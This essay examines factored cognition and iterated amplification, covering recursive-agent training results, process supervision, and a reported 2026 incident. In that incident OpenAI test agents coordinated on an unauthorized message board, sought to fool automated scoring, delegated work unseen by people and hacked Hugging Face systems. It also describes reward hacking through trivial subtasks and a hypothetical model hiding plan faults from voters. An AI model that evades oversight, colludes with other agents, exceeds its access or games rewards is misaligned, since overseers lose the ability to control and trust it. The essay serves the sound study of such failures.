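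Their results on a set of reasoning puzzles give more information about the quality of the splits. The newer GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent of the puzzles alone, 50.6 per cent when it could write code and subquestions, and 65.6 per cent when the researchers also gave it hints about how to split them. The effect varied widely by subject. Without the hints, writing code and subquestions raised its score on chess problems from 36.6 to 93 per cent, but lowered it from 26 to 5.6 per cent on mathematics and from 40.4 to 11 per cent on computer science. With the hints, it did better in every subject than it did alone. So for some kinds of problem, splitting helped the model only when people told it how to split. This fits Saunders's idea of working out the splits in advance, but these puzzles were designed as linked subproblems, and questions about transit policy don't come with such a structure.

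### Training a model to direct its own copies

Zhang and colleagues mostly used existing models as they were. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a single model to work at every node of a tree. Each copy can do its task itself or write subtasks for further copies, which can do the same up to a set depth. Training rewards a copy according to

R = s + λ × (the share of its subtasks that succeeded),

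where s is its success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bonus for delegating well. For two of the three kinds of task, the researchers left the bonus out.

| Task | Single model | Tree of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, with room for little text | 24% | 95% |
| Crafting game, with room for plenty of text | 73% | 96% |
| Hardest crafting tasks, with room for plenty of text | 20% | 88% |
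| Questions about long game transcripts (average score) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Web research questions | 24% | 40% |

In the crafting game, the model has to make an item, and it may first have to make the ingredients from other ingredients. It trained only on tasks of medium difficulty, so its success on the hardest ones shows that it had learned something general about this game. The web research result is less certain, since it comes from 50 questions, of which the single model answered 12 and the tree 20. On the questions both could answer, the tree took about 121 steps and the single model about five, so some of the gain may come from doing more work rather than from splitting.

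Companies train models this way too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which a trained model directs up to 100 others through up to 1,500 coordinated steps. In *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025), an "organizer" model divides a question among workers, and training rewards it for getting the final answer right, following the required format and having the workers think at the same time. The design in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) is the closest match to weak HCH, since each copy of the model reads only the text of its own subproblem and returns only its answer.

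These systems are evidence for part of the factored cognition hypothesis. Copies that each see a fragment can together do things that one copy can't, even when one copy has room for all the text. Ought never managed to show this with people. But a crafting recipe already lists the parts of the problem, and a long transcript can be cut into sections. Gandhi and colleagues say that most of their subtasks resembled smaller versions of the task above them, and that real work often needs subtasks of different kinds. None of these systems tests the step that cousin_it and Zhu doubted, where somebody has to have an idea that isn't in the question. H might also be unable to do what the model can do by splitting.

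### What the training rewards

The alignment rationale depends on H endorsing every step, and on that point the systems compare with iterated amplification as follows:

| System | Who splits | Who combines | What decides whether a step is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | H or H' | H or H' | H's own judgment |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed rule | The model | People's ratings of each summary |
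| Reppert and colleagues | Mostly developers | The developers' program and a model | Correct answers that the developers already have |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | A model that follows worked examples | The same model | Likeness to the examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model | The model's code | Mostly nothing beyond the model's earlier training |
| Gandhi and colleagues | The model | The model | Success at the task and its subtasks |
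| *The Era of Agentic Organization* | The organizer model | The organizer model | Correct final answers, format and parallel work |

The rationale still applies best in the book experiment. Anyone can read a rule that cuts text by length and see that it has no hidden purpose. People also judged how the model combined the pieces, though without seeing what the pieces had left out. The rationale applies fairly well to Ought's work too, because the developers understood the steps they wrote, even though they kept the ones that raised the score.

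A model rewarded only for results cannot replace H in splitting questions, because it learns to split them in whatever way earns the reward, whether or not a person would approve. Suppose a developer trains a model to design transit plans and rewards it when a plan wins a local vote. A useful subquestion might be "Which faults in this plan will residents fail to notice?" A careful H would never ask that in order to hide the faults, but training would favor a model that did.

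Gandhi and colleagues saw a harmless case of this. In one experiment, they based the bonus on the number of subtasks that succeeded instead of the share. With λ = 0.4, a copy that failed at its own task but handed out ten trivial ones would get 4 points, while a copy that did its task alone would get 1. The model learned to launch a growing number of easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. Basing the bonus on the share prevented this. But they could see the problem because a program checked whether the model had made the right item.

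Iterated amplification was supposed to work without that kind of check, because Christiano and colleagues wanted it for questions where nobody can score the result. A system that needs the score can't replace H on those questions.

Even when someone can check the final answer, the lack of a score for subtasks is a problem. For two of their three kinds of task, Gandhi and colleagues had to use another language model to judge whether a copy had done what its parent asked. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) has the agent write its own criteria for each subtask and judge itself by them. The paper warns that if the success of the task also determined the reward for writing criteria, the two skills could adapt to each other and raise the marks without any real improvement, so an outside judge has to assess the criteria. A question like how much a city should discount future costs has no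 correct answer at the top of the tree either, so every mark in the tree would depend on some judge. A human judge would bring back all the doubts about human judgment, and if the judge were a model, someone would have to justify its standards.

A developer might instead train the model on questions with known answers and hope that it splits other questions as well. Some skill seems to carry over. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting tasks, and its scores on four unrelated tests improved by a median of 28 per cent. But a model can get better at splitting questions about values and still split them in a way that H would not endorse, and no score would show this.

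### Letting people judge each step

A good reply is that people can control the subquestions without inventing them. A model could propose a split, and people could accept or reject it. This is a form of *process supervision*, which Reppert and colleagues describe as training a model either to imitate human steps or to take steps that people endorse. H's judgment would again be the standard. The model's proposals would also help because people in Ought's experiments had difficulty finding good splits, and it is often easier to recognize a good question than to think of one.

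Training for results seems to take less human time than imitation, but still a lot. In the book experiment, comparing two summaries took a person about 1.8 minutes, while writing one took 6.5 minutes. At that rate, judging ten million steps would take 300,000 hours, or 150 years of full-time work, so people would have to judge a sample and train a model to predict their verdicts on the rest. That model would have the same trouble with rare questions as H'.

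Training on results may also outperform process supervision. Reppert and colleagues cite a comparison by Uesato and others on mathematical word problems, where feedback on each step made the reasoning more correct and easier to follow but required more labels from people. They expected that without much better tools, training on results would eventually perform better. The systems of 2025 and 2026 partly support this. But step-by-step feedback doesn't have to make a system weaker. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, the model solved 89 per cent of the crafting tasks when each copy got a reward for its own subtask, compared with 79 per cent when all copies shared the reward for the final result. That feedback measured whether a subtask had succeeded, though, and a person who rejects a successful step because it is manipulative does give up some performance.

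People can also endorse only what they see. The tests at Anthropic suggest that separate copies make the written steps a better guide to the answer, but each copy still produces its own answer in a way nobody can read directly. If a more capable model does more of the work inside a single step, or writes reasoning that is harder to follow, people approve less of what matters. Splitting more finely would help, but it would also lose more context, the problem that turned a dance into a marriage proposal.

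### Copies that communicate outside the tree

HCH also assumes that copies communicate only through the tree, so if H approves a question and its answer, no other message has influenced them. This is true of HCH by definition, but somebody has to enforce it in a real system.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Many believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to fool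 the automated scoring. About 700 eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

The agents also divided up the work. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. The investigators examined the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this one. The agents had in effect built their own tree of questions, none of which a person had seen or approved.

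OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, and nobody had trained them to imitate a prudent person. The incident was therefore not a test of amplification, and it doesn't show that copies of H would behave like this. But it matters for any plan to put models trained for results at the nodes and rely on people to check the steps. A reviewer who reads one agent's task and answer may find nothing wrong with either, and never learn that another agent assigned the task. Separation also protected factored decomposition against misleading cues, and a shared message board would remove that protection.

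The investigators themselves tried to judge a huge number of steps after the fact. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they considered it "completely infeasible" to read the records by hand in the time they had. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, which he calls "very credulous".

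A supporter of amplification could answer that three people with six days are a poor substitute for oversight built into every round of training, and that people who split up the checking would do it better. That is plausible, and a developer could also limit agents to a recorded channel and stop any run in which they use another. But the checking would still depend on assistants that read what the agents wrote. If those assistants believe a bad argument because it sounds reasonable, their report to the person above them will repeat it.
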